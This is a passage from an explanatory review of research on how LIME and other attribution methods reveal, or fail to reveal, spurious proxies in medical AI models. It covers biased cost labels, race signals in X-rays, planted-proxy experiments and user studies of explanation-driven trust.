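A model can predict its target accurately and still be unfair if the target is the wrong one. American health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a widely used program that predicted patients' health-care costs. According to SCAN Health Plan's slides about the study, *dissecting algorithmic bias*, the software covered 70 million patients a year.

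The program was trained to predict cost as a label proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for illness. It predicted cost accurately, but health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients because Black patients have less access to care. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that correcting this disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

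As a hypothetical example, two patients have equally severe diabetes and heart failure. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year. The other lives far from a clinic, misses appointments and costs $7,000. A model that predicted cost perfectly would rank the first patient higher, and tests of its cost predictions would find no errors. Testing it at another hospital wouldn't help if the same kinds of patients have trouble getting care there.

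Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias through a subgroup audit. They took Black and white patients with the same score and compared their health, using signs such as uncontrolled illness. An audit like this requires data on patients' race, a measure of health that is separate from the training target, and someone who suspects that the target might be a problem.

### Race in medical images

Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues found in *Reading Race* (2021; journal version 2022, with Gichoya as first author) that neural networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists cannot do. They used three chest X-ray collections with more than 240,000 patients. The AUC for identifying Black patients was between 0.95 and 0.99 within each collection and at least 0.96 when they tested a network on a different collection. Networks for CT scans, mammograms and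 X-rays of the hand and neck scored somewhat lower, but still far above chance.

The obvious explanations accounted for little of the networks' ability to identify race. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of about 0.55 at best, and the diseases recorded for each patient reached only 0.61. Removing information about bone density from the X-rays left the networks' AUC at about 0.95. The networks could also identify race from every part of the image, and from images filtered to keep only the fine detail or only the broad shapes.

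In an experiment more relevant to clinical software, Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained only to detect disease, froze every layer but the last, and replaced that one with a new layer trained to predict race from the features the network had already learned. The AUC was 0.86, so those features contained information about race even though nobody had trained the original network to recognise it.

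This doesn't prove that the model used race when it diagnosed disease, since a network can carry information that doesn't affect its output. The ink and pneumonia studies found errors caused by a proxy, while this experiment shows only that a proxy was available to the model. But earlier studies had found that some imaging models perform differently by race, and using race as a proxy could be one reason. A radiologist checking the model's work wouldn't notice if it did this, because radiologists can't see race in an X-ray. Comparing the model's error rates between racial groups would reveal the harm, but it wouldn't show what caused it.

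### What a LIME list would have shown

None of these discoveries were made with LIME. The last column of the table is an inference from how LIME works, and researchers can test it by deliberately planting proxies.

| Proxy | How researchers found it | Could a LIME list show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Readable rules, then a readable additive model | Yes, as a named column |
| Timing of blood tests | Simple models with and without timing | Only if timing is a column |
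| Source of the X-ray | Outside data, then training sets with different pneumonia rates | The metal token perhaps, the other clues probably not |
| Ink on skin | Photographs of the same mole with and without ink | Depends on how LIME hides a patch |
| COVID-19 markers and shoulder position | Outside data, heat maps, then edited X-rays | The marker yes, the position only indirectly |
| Sharpness and contrast | Models that each test for one property | No |
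| Cost in place of illness | Subgroup audit | No |
| Race in X-rays | A new final layer on a disease model | No |

Asthma is the most favourable case for LIME, but a reader could still miss the fault. The pneumonia records have 46 columns and LIME lists ten features by default for tables, so asthma would have to rank among the ten strongest for that patient. For most patients, who don't have asthma, the bar would be labelled "asthma = no" and count towards death, which is a less striking form of the same fault. The reader would also have to notice that the bar is odd. Everyone on the 1990s project could see that the asthma rule was strange, but nobody there noticed the similar patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease.

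Missing values can make a LIME bar look medically sensible when it isn't. In the pneumonia data, a heart rate of zero means that nobody measured it or that staff assumed it was normal, and 91% of patients have a zero. All three of LIME's quartile boundaries would therefore be zero, so the bar could only compare "zero" with "any recorded rate". If a zero counted against a prediction of death, a clinician might read the bar as evidence about the patient's heart, when it would mostly reflect that staff had seen no reason to record a rate.

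By default, LIME hides a patch of an image by filling it with the patch's average colour, which could make it miss the effect of ink in the skin photographs. A patch of solid violet ink would still be violet, so its weight could be close to zero even if the ink had changed the diagnosis. A developer who chose a fixed, skin-like colour would have a better chance of finding the problem. The left-right markers on X-rays are easier to detect, because averaging blurs a white letter into its dark background. LIME might also highlight the shoulders in a COVID-19 X-ray, but the highlighting wouldn't show that the model relied on their height in the frame.

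The other clues to the source of an X-ray are harder for LIME to detect because there are so many of them. If 36 of 49 regions can identify the hospital, about 18 of them remain visible in a typical perturbed sample, which has half of its patches hidden. The network could then identify the hospital almost regardless of which patches were hidden, so LIME would give no single patch much weight. This comparison is rough because Zech and colleagues' regions came from deep inside the network, where each contains information from a wider area of the image.

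As with the sepia photographs, LIME has no patch to highlight for sharpness, contrast or race. Even if it highlighted a patch that was informative about race, the explanation would be of little use, because a radiologist would see only ordinary anatomy there.

A label proxy can't appear as a bar in a LIME chart because it is the output that LIME is explaining. For the hypothetical patient who misses appointments, the list might show "few specialist visits" lowering the score. That would be a faithful explanation of a cost model, and it would also sound reasonable to a clinician who believed the score measured illness. High past spending at the top of another patient's list might make someone ask what the program was predicting, but they could find out faster by reading its documentation.

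A reassuring attribution doesn't prove that a model is free of proxies. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a COVID-19 model by Bassi and Attux that classified X-rays after a first network had isolated the lungs. The model's heat maps, which weren't made with LIME, matched the areas that radiologists had marked as potentially important, but Bassi and Attux's experiments still showed bias from the source of the images.

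## Experiments with deliberately planted proxies

Researchers who plant a proxy in the training data know what a faithful explanation should reveal, so they can test whether people find the proxy. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in 2016, and people using LIME did well. Later experiments with other attribution methods, some using X-rays, had much weaker results when participants had no reason to suspect a particular proxy.

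### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies, choosing pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" if there wasn't, whatever the animal looked like.

They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations. Three evaluators read the answers independently, and a majority vote decided whether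 each student had mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before seeing LIME | After seeing LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a big change, even for a small study. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look without explanations, and the study had no comparison group to test this. The two mistakes were also a strong hint, because the background explained both. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test data often share the training data's proxies, so users of a medical model may not get a hint like this.

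### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues ran two more experiments with the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting". For the first, they trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words from the training data by hand. They collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity to test both versions on new material.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
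|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by performance on the held-out posts would have picked the original model, which did only slightly better than chance on the web pages.

Crowd workers with basic knowledge of religion, but no expertise in machine learning, compared the two classifiers. Each worker saw six posts with both classifiers' explanations side by side and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Each explanation showed at most six words. Ribeiro and colleagues ran four versions of the test, with 100 workers each. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler method that removes one word at a time, and the researchers picked the posts either at random or by submodular pick, LIME's procedure for choosing representative cases.

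Workers were good at identifying the better classifier in all four versions, and they did best with LIME and submodular pick. Since the simpler method also worked, much of the benefit came from seeing any reasonable list of words. No group saw the posts without explanations, but Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on the same newsgroup data and still missed its serious problems, so the lists probably did help.

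In the second experiment, crowd workers repaired the original classifier. Each worker read explanations of ten posts, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words the classifier shouldn't use. The first ten workers produced ten retrained classifiers. Five new workers then cleaned each of these, producing 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers didn't know those pages existed. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier took about 11 minutes of work.

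With submodular pick, the workers removed an average of 200 words over the three rounds, compared with 157 when the posts were chosen at random. At least half of the workers agreed on 174 of the 200. People with no training in machine learning therefore improved a bad model quickly and mostly agreed on what was wrong with it.

Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated the choice between two models. They added ten artificial features to the book and DVD reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other, so it was a weak clue to the class. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both and was useless for predicting the class. They trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1% but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%.

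The simulated user read a few explanations for each forest and marked every artificial feature in them as untrustworthy. It then estimated how many predictions depended on the marked features and chose the forest with fewer such predictions. Over 800 runs, the user chose the better forest more often with LIME than with explanations made by removing one word at a time. Submodular pick helped most when the user read only a few explanations.

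But the simulated user recognised any artificial feature it was shown. The experiment therefore tests whether LIME lists the bad features, and can't show whether a person would realise that they are bad.

### Why these proxies were easy to spot

Snow and "Posting" are easy to recognise as poor reasons for the predictions, because a husky in snow is still a husky and the word "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. Medical proxies, such as "few specialist visits" in the cost model example, can be much harder to recognise.

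LIME also had a component for each of these proxies, because snow fills whole patches of a photograph and "Posting" is a single word, but it has no component for the sharpness of an X-ray.

The crowd workers who chose between classifiers also had the advantage of seeing both lists at once, so they only had to decide which was worse. A clinician with one piece of software has no second list for comparison and must decide whether the one it shows is bad enough to reject the prediction.

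Planted proxies may make explanations look more useful than they are in practice. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that evaluations that use them might not carry over to real-world use, and calls for a shared collection of carefully designed decoy datasets and faulty models.

### Birds in the sky and dogs in the bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested 15 attribution methods, including LIME, on a neural network with a planted proxy. They pasted pictures of birds onto sky and dogs onto bamboo forest, and trained the network to tell the animals apart. It classified empty pictures of sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy, which showed that it had learned the backgrounds.

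A faithful heat map should therefore highlight the background. Adebayo and colleagues compared each method's heat maps with two versions of the correct answer. The first gave all the weight to the background. The second also accounted for how the method coloured the background when no animal was in front of it. They measured similarity with SSIM, an index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

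LIME ranked ninth of the 15 methods on the first version, with a score of 0.59, and third on the second, with 0.88. So it did point to the background, about as well as most other methods. But the scores depend heavily on which answer is treated as correct. Another method, VarGrad, scored 0.075 on the first version and 0.98, the highest score of all, on the second.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier for sale. One classifier had learned the backgrounds instead of the dogs. The heat maps came from integrated gradients and two simpler methods, not from LIME:

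- Gradient measures how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in each pixel.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture.

| Heat map | Median rating, sound classifier | Median rating, background classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

Most testers noticed that the heat maps for the background classifier didn't highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the classifier. With two of the three methods, testers rated the faulty classifier clearly lower, so the result is mixed. LIME might have done better or worse, because its large patches look quite different from a grainy gradient map.

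The testers rejected other faulty classifiers more firmly, but mostly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. For a classifier trained on wrongly labelled pictures, the median ratings were 1, 2 and 1. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently in tasks where they have no expertise. A patient can't check a diagnosis the way someone who recognises a beagle can check a predicted breed without an explanation.

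The heat maps did little to reveal wrong labels. In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues trained one network with some labels wrong and another with the same labels correct. The two networks' heat maps for a mislabelled picture looked much the same, with similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 across all the methods, including LIME. A hospital that relied on heat maps to find wrong diagnoses in its training data could easily miss them.

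### Hospital tags on X-rays

The 2020 test had no check for false alarms, so a method that highlighted the background of every picture could have scored well. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added this check and used medical images. They trained networks to judge skeletal maturity from children's hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and classify dog breeds. They did not test LIME.

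The researchers planted three proxies: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. On the hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag "MGH" on every training image of a child in the pre-puberty group. To confirm that a network had learned the proxy, they added the tag to X-rays it had placed in other groups and counted how often its prediction changed to pre-puberty. They classed a network as faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every proxy and group.

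The table shows the SSIM scores for the hand X-rays. A correct heat map highlights only the proxy. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that keeps only positive signals.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag present, network relies on it: heat map against correct answer | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
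| Tag present, network ignores it: heat map against the same answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag absent: faulty network's heat map against sound network's | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blur present, network relies on it: heat map against correct answer | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The first row suggests that the methods can reveal a tag the network relies on, but the second suggests that they also highlight the tag when the network ignores it. A user would therefore have learned very little from seeing the tag highlighted. On the knee X-rays, SmoothGrad scored 0.49 when the network relied on the tag and 0.48 when it didn't. For the dogs, the gradient method's heat maps were closer to "only the tag matters" when the network ignored the tag (0.76) than when it relied on it (0.71).

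LIME might raise fewer false alarms, since a patch that doesn't affect the model's prediction should in theory get a weight near zero. But it would have trouble if the tag shared a patch with something else. Adebayo and colleagues tried to isolate the proxies with software that divides an image into segments, as LIME does. This worked for the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

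The third row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look only at X-rays without it. Adebayo and colleagues interpret it as showing that the methods don't alert such a user to the fault. This isn't obvious from the numbers. By the paper's rule of thumb, a similarity between 0.2 and 0.4 is weak, so three of the four methods produced fairly different heat maps for the faulty and sound networks. But a user normally has only one network, and wouldn't know that its heat maps should look different.

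### Judging a model without a suspect

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge classifiers of dog breeds. The researchers told only one of two groups that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal. They compared SmoothGrad, two methods that aren't feature attributions, and no explanation at all. Of the two other methods, concept activation measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user must specify, such as a tag. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

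These are the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not" recommended) to 5 ("definitely"):

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without explanations, people who hadn't heard about the possible fault rated the faulty model 4, the same as the sound one. With each of the three kinds of explanation, they rated the faulty model 3, and Adebayo and colleagues mark these results as statistically significant. The explanations made people more doubtful, but they did not reject the model, since 3 is the middle of the scale. With training-point ranking, people were just as doubtful about the sound model.

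Telling people about a possible fault didn't help much by itself. Those who had no explanation still rated the faulty model 4, and those who used SmoothGrad still rated it 3. Only those who used concept activation rejected it, and that method works only if someone already knows which concept to test.

### Clues that only a computer can see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the 2022 X-ray study underestimates explanations because its measures are hard to interpret. In one of their tests, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known proxies, where a perfect method scored 1. Their criticism of the similarity scores is fair, but it doesn't affect the study with 200 people.

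Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human user with a second classifier, which took an explanation as input and predicted whether the model behind it relied on a planted proxy. They used simple computer-generated shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the proxy. For each proxy they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each.

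With heat maps from integrated gradients, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of shapes and at least 98% of the time on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second set, it was just as accurate for pictures that didn't contain the proxy and belonged to classes unrelated to the proxy. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of the fault in those heat maps.

This shows that heat maps can contain information about a proxy that people miss, which is promising for automated checks. However, the second classifier was trained on 70 models with the same proxy it had to detect. A hospital couldn't train such a detector for a proxy that nobody had thought of. Cardozo and colleagues also didn't test LIME or medical images.

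### Confirming a proxy and discovering one

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from their 2022 experiments that an attribution can confirm that a model relies on a visible proxy the user already suspects, but isn't a dependable way to discover a proxy. They advise users to choose images that contain the suspected proxy and explain the model's output for the class that the proxy predicts. To check whether a pneumonia model relies on a metal marker, for instance, a developer would explain the pneumonia score for X-rays that show the marker.

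One such explanation isn't enough to show that a model relies on a watermark. As *ExSum* (2022) points out, that claim means the model is likely to do so in any image with the watermark, not only in the few that people have looked at.

The evidence only partly supports the distinction. The students in the husky experiment did discover the proxy, since nobody had told them about the snow and 13 more of them mentioned it after seeing LIME's explanations. The crowd workers also found bad words without a list of suspect words. But in both experiments, the examples people saw happened to contain the proxy, and it was obviously absurd once they noticed it. Discovery seems possible under those conditions, but a user can't tell in advance whether the conditions hold.

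Attributions can also mislead someone checking for a proxy they already suspect. The blur barely showed in the heat maps, even though the researchers knew where to look, and the maps highlighted the tag for networks that ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yilun Zhou, LIME's co-inventor Ribeiro and others, which also found attributions ineffective for proxies that aren't visible. They also cite work on text by Bastings and colleagues, in which success depended on the task, the proxy and the dataset.

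LIME explanations are hard to interpret when nobody has planted a proxy. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) used LIME to compare three models on lung CT scans from a single site. The models' predictions correlated above 0.99, but their LIME explanations correlated below 0.26. The paper concludes that the models relied on completely different parts of the scans. That may be true, but LIME's instability could account for some of the difference, and a low correlation can't show which models, if any, relied on the wrong part.

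Changing the input directly is a better test than an attribution for a proxy that someone already suspects, and Adebayo and colleagues used it to establish which of their networks were faulty. A hospital could do the same with 100 of its own X-rays by running the model on each one with and without the tag. That takes 200 runs, a fifth of the number LIME uses by default to explain a single image.

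## Experiments with patients and other lay people

The crowd workers who compared the newsgroup classifiers knew enough about religion to see that the word "Posting" was a bad clue to atheism. A patient looking at an explanation of an X-ray or a skin photograph usually lacks comparable medical knowledge. The main experiments on whether explanations can still help such people used students and online volunteers, who judged other people's records and images rather than making decisions about their own care.

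### What the experiments measure

Researchers have used four main measures:

- Simulation accuracy is how often a person correctly predicts the model's output. In forward simulation the person predicts the output for a new case. In counterfactual simulation they see a case and its output, then predict what the model will do with an altered version.
- Accuracy with right advice is how often the person reaches the correct answer when the model is correct.
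- Accuracy with wrong advice is how often they reach it when the model is mistaken.
- Confidence is how sure they are of their answer. It is useful only if people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

Simulation accuracy tests whether people understand the model. Someone could predict every output and still not know which ones were mistakes, so measuring people's accuracy separately for correct and incorrect advice comes closer to testing what a patient needs. An explanation that helps people tell good advice from bad should raise their accuracy when the advice is right without lowering it when the advice is wrong. If it only makes people follow the model more often, their accuracy will rise when the advice is right and fall when it is wrong. An average over all cases can hide the fall if the model is usually right, because most of the cases will be ones where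 following it helps.

### Predicting a model's output with LIME

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether LIME and four other methods help people predict a model's output more accurately. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, so they were probably more comfortable with numbers than most patients. One neural network labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and another used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, so neither task was medical.

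In the forward test, participants studied 16 cases with the correct answers and the model's outputs, then predicted the outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for an altered case, first without an explanation of the original case and then with one. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases so that nobody could do well just by working out the correct answer.

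| Data | Average score before explanations | Change with LIME | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 70.7% | +11.3 points | +2.4 to +20.1 |
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 point | −8.6 to +10.6 |

LIME on tables was the only combination of method and data with a clear improvement. Some of the gain could have come from studying the same cases twice, but participants with the other methods also did this and improved much less. Chance is a bigger concern, because Hase and Bansal made ten such comparisons, and even if none of the methods worked, there would be about a 13% chance of at least one result this strong. The finding is encouraging for clinical use because many clinical models use tables, but it needs repeating with patient data.

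One of the film reviews shows how LIME can fail with text. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but changing three of the words made it negative. LIME had listed all three, along with two others, but gave each a weight of less than 0.04. The intercept was 0.91, so by LIME's formula the review would have stayed firmly positive even with all five words removed, and a participant who understood the explanation perfectly would have made the wrong prediction.

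Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. LIME got the highest average rating for both kinds of data, although it had hardly helped participants predict the model's output on the reviews. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the model better with explanations they rated more highly. Patients' stated preferences are therefore weak evidence of which explanations help them.

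### LIME against counterfactual X-rays

The most direct test of LIME with lay people and medical images comes from Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*. They trained a neural network to distinguish chest X-rays with signs of pneumonia from normal ones, which it did with 91.7% accuracy. They then recruited volunteers online and analysed the answers of 118 people, only eight of whom had any experience in health care. Each person saw one of three kinds of explanation:

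- LIME highlighted the five patches that counted most towards the prediction. Mertes and colleagues left out the patches that counted against it because they had confused people in a pilot study.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), another attribution method, traces the output back through the network to give each pixel a share of the credit.
- A counterfactual image showed the same X-ray, altered so that the network would give the opposite diagnosis.

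To make the counterfactual images, Mertes and colleagues trained one network to turn normal X-rays into pneumonia X-rays and another to do the reverse. They trained two more networks to distinguish the altered images from real ones, so that the first two would learn to make realistic changes. Training also penalised the first two networks when converting an image to the other class and back didn't restore the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. Mertes and colleagues added a penalty of their own for any altered image that the pneumonia classifier didn't assign to the other class. With this penalty, 95% of the altered images changed the classifier's prediction, compared with 38% without it.

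Participants saw 12 X-rays, and the classifier was wrong about six of them. For each X-ray, they gave their own diagnosis, then predicted the classifier's, using a slider to fade between the X-ray and the explanation. After each prediction, they found out what the classifier had decided.

People who saw counterfactual images predicted the classifier's decisions much better than those who saw LIME explanations. The difference was 1.55 standard deviations, so if the scores followed a bell curve, the average person in the counterfactual group did better than about 94% of the LIME group. The advantage over LRP was almost as large. The counterfactual group was also more satisfied with the explanations.

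However, the prediction task favoured counterfactual images. Participants had to predict the classifier's diagnosis of the same X-ray whose explanation they saw, and a counterfactual image always moves away from that diagnosis. The classifier had probably predicted pneumonia if the lungs became clearer as someone moved the slider, and healthy lungs if they became cloudier. Participants could get most answers right this way without learning anything about other X-rays. Hase and Bansal had warned about this problem two years earlier, and in their forward test they explained one set of cases and tested people on another.

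Mertes and colleagues also asked participants to describe what the classifier based its predictions on, and the images revealed less of the answer to this question. Participants scored points for mentioning cloudiness in the lungs or a related feature, such as contrast. The counterfactual group again did better than the LIME group, but by a smaller margin (0.66 standard deviations). People who had seen LIME or LRP often named places instead, such as the abdomen or the armpits. LIME can only highlight places, so it could not show that the important feature was cloudiness.

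Still, some of the answers about places may have been correct. Mertes and colleagues had good reason to think that the classifier used cloudiness, because its training labels depended on it. But they didn't test whether the classifier ignored everything outside the lungs, and other pneumonia models have used markers at the edge of the image. An answer that named only the abdomen got no points, even if the classifier had used it.

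The LIME group rated the system about as trustworthy as the counterfactual group did, but was much worse at predicting its output. Mertes and colleagues suggest that this trust may not have been justified. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether LIME helped people, made no difference or confused them. It also didn't test whether people could recognise the classifier's six mistakes.

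Developers still use GANterfactual as a benchmark. In September 2026, *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* compared its own technique with GANterfactual and a newer method based on diffusion models.

A smaller study also ranked LIME below another method. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain*, Knapič, Främling and colleagues (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and CIU (Contextual Importance and Utility) on one set of medical images. CIU estimates how much a feature could change the output and how favourable its current value is. Three groups of 20 people each used a different method, and Knapič and colleagues report that CIU gave better support for decisions and was easier to understand. Groups this small can differ substantially by chance. As in the GANterfactual study, every group had an explanation, so the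 ranking doesn't show whether LIME was better than no explanation.

### Right and wrong advice about moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of incorrect AI advice. They didn't test LIME, but one of their explanations was a Grad-CAM heat map, which, like LIME, shows people where to look. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

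In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training decided whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, half of each kind, with light and dark skin equally represented. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was right about ten and wrong about two for every participant. Everyone judged each photograph both with and without the classifier's advice, which came in one of four forms:

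- the prediction and the classifier's confidence, with no explanation
- the same with a heat map
- the same with similar photographs that had the predicted diagnosis
- the same with a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model from 2023 that can process images.

The table shows how the advice changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Form of advice | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
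|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures come from the 2025 preprint. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), which describes the published version, also reports 13.4, 21.1 and 14.6. Xu gives "about 13%" and "about 21%" in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his university department, Columbia DBMI.

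None of the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Each one raised accuracy more than the prediction alone did when the classifier was right, and lowered it more when the classifier was wrong, as happens when people simply follow the advice more often. The heat map had almost no effect, with both differences under one point. This is discouraging for LIME's highlighted patches, though a test of LIME itself might turn out differently.

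Written explanations have the best result in the last column only because the classifier was right five times out of six. If people had responded in the same way to a classifier that was right half of the time, their accuracy would have fallen by 3.9 points with written explanations and by 3.0 with the prediction alone. By the same arithmetic, written explanations lead to higher accuracy than the prediction alone only if the classifier is right more than about 58% of the time. Even in the experiment, the differences in overall accuracy between the four forms of advice weren't statistically significant.

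Following the classifier was reasonable in this experiment. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with advice, but agreeing with the classifier every time would have given 83.3%. A lay person who can't judge a mole may do best to follow a good classifier, with or without an explanation. However, the explanations gave participants no way to recognise when the classifier was wrong.

The average also gives all mistakes equal weight, although missing a melanoma is more dangerous than a false alarm. Accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11.1 points, which implies a gain of only about one point on melanomas. The advice therefore prevented some false alarms but barely helped people find cancers. Without advice, people were about three points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Advice from a classifier trained to perform similarly on both roughly halved that gap.

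### Why a written explanation is not a feature attribution

The written explanations were less closely tied to the classifier than a LIME list would have been. One neural network classified the mole, and a different model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for the classification. LIME computes its weights from the classifier's outputs, and Grad-CAM uses signals from inside the network. A language model given a photograph and a predicted diagnosis can write a convincing case for that diagnosis without measuring anything about the classifier.

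Suppose two classifiers both label a mole as melanoma, one because of its irregular border and the other because of surgical ink on the skin. LIME should weight the image patches differently for each classifier, if one of the patches captures the ink. But a language model that is given only the photograph and the word "melanoma" cannot distinguish the two classifiers. It would probably write about the border for both, which might be good dermatology but would be a false account of the second classifier.

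In one of Xu and colleagues' cases, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the text supported the mistake by noting that the mole's two halves had different shapes. Xu and colleagues found that the texts rarely described features that were absent. More often, the texts cited signs of melanoma that were only partly present or hard to see, which a lay person was unlikely to notice.

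People found even poor text explanations persuasive. Three dermatologists scored every explanation for correctness and usefulness. Among low-scoring explanations of correct predictions, texts raised people's accuracy about 12 points more than heat maps did and about nine points more than similar photographs did. When the classifier was wrong, the texts also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. Xu and colleagues suggest that readers must work out for themselves what a heat map's colours mean, while a text gives them a complete story.

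These results are a reason for caution about software that turns a LIME list into fluent sentences, because the sentences could be more persuasive than the weights justify. They don't show that LIME itself misleads people to the same extent. Xu and colleagues note that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, and that more advanced models could have different effects.

### Physicians on a harder task

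In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They typed in their three most likely diagnoses from a photograph of a skin condition, without the patient's history or an examination. The advice came in the same four forms but from a different classifier, which was right about 79% of the time.

Without advice, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct for 11.5% of the photographs. Advice raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points. The gain was largest with the prediction alone (25.8 points) and smallest with the written explanations (17.7 points), but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Only the heat maps and written explanations made physicians significantly more confident. With the written explanations, though, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.49, compared with 0.08 without advice).

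Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' training protected them. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's report on the study for MIT, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the advice against it. This is plausible, but the physicians' low starting accuracy is another possible reason. Someone who gets a photograph wrong without advice can't lose accuracy by following wrong advice. Lay people started at nearly 70%, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy much more.

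Xu and colleagues gave the same photographs to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. The students relied on the advice more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This fairer comparison than the one with lay people supports the idea that experience helps.

One of the study's measures of reliance is less convincing, because it can count people as deferential even if they ignored the classifier. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they were correct on some photographs where the classifier was right but on none where it was wrong. Each participant saw only two or three photographs with wrong advice. A physician who ignored the classifier and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of getting two such photographs wrong, and could then count as deferential. For a lay person with 70% accuracy, the chance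 would be about 9%.

One of the study's more worrying findings is that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead, but part of this pattern comes from how the study defines deference. Lay people classed as deferential had an accuracy of 65.8% before they saw any advice, compared with 72.5% for the rest. Less skilled people are more likely to misjudge both photographs with wrong advice, and so be classed as deferential, whether or not they follow the classifier.

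### Judging first and comparing similar cases

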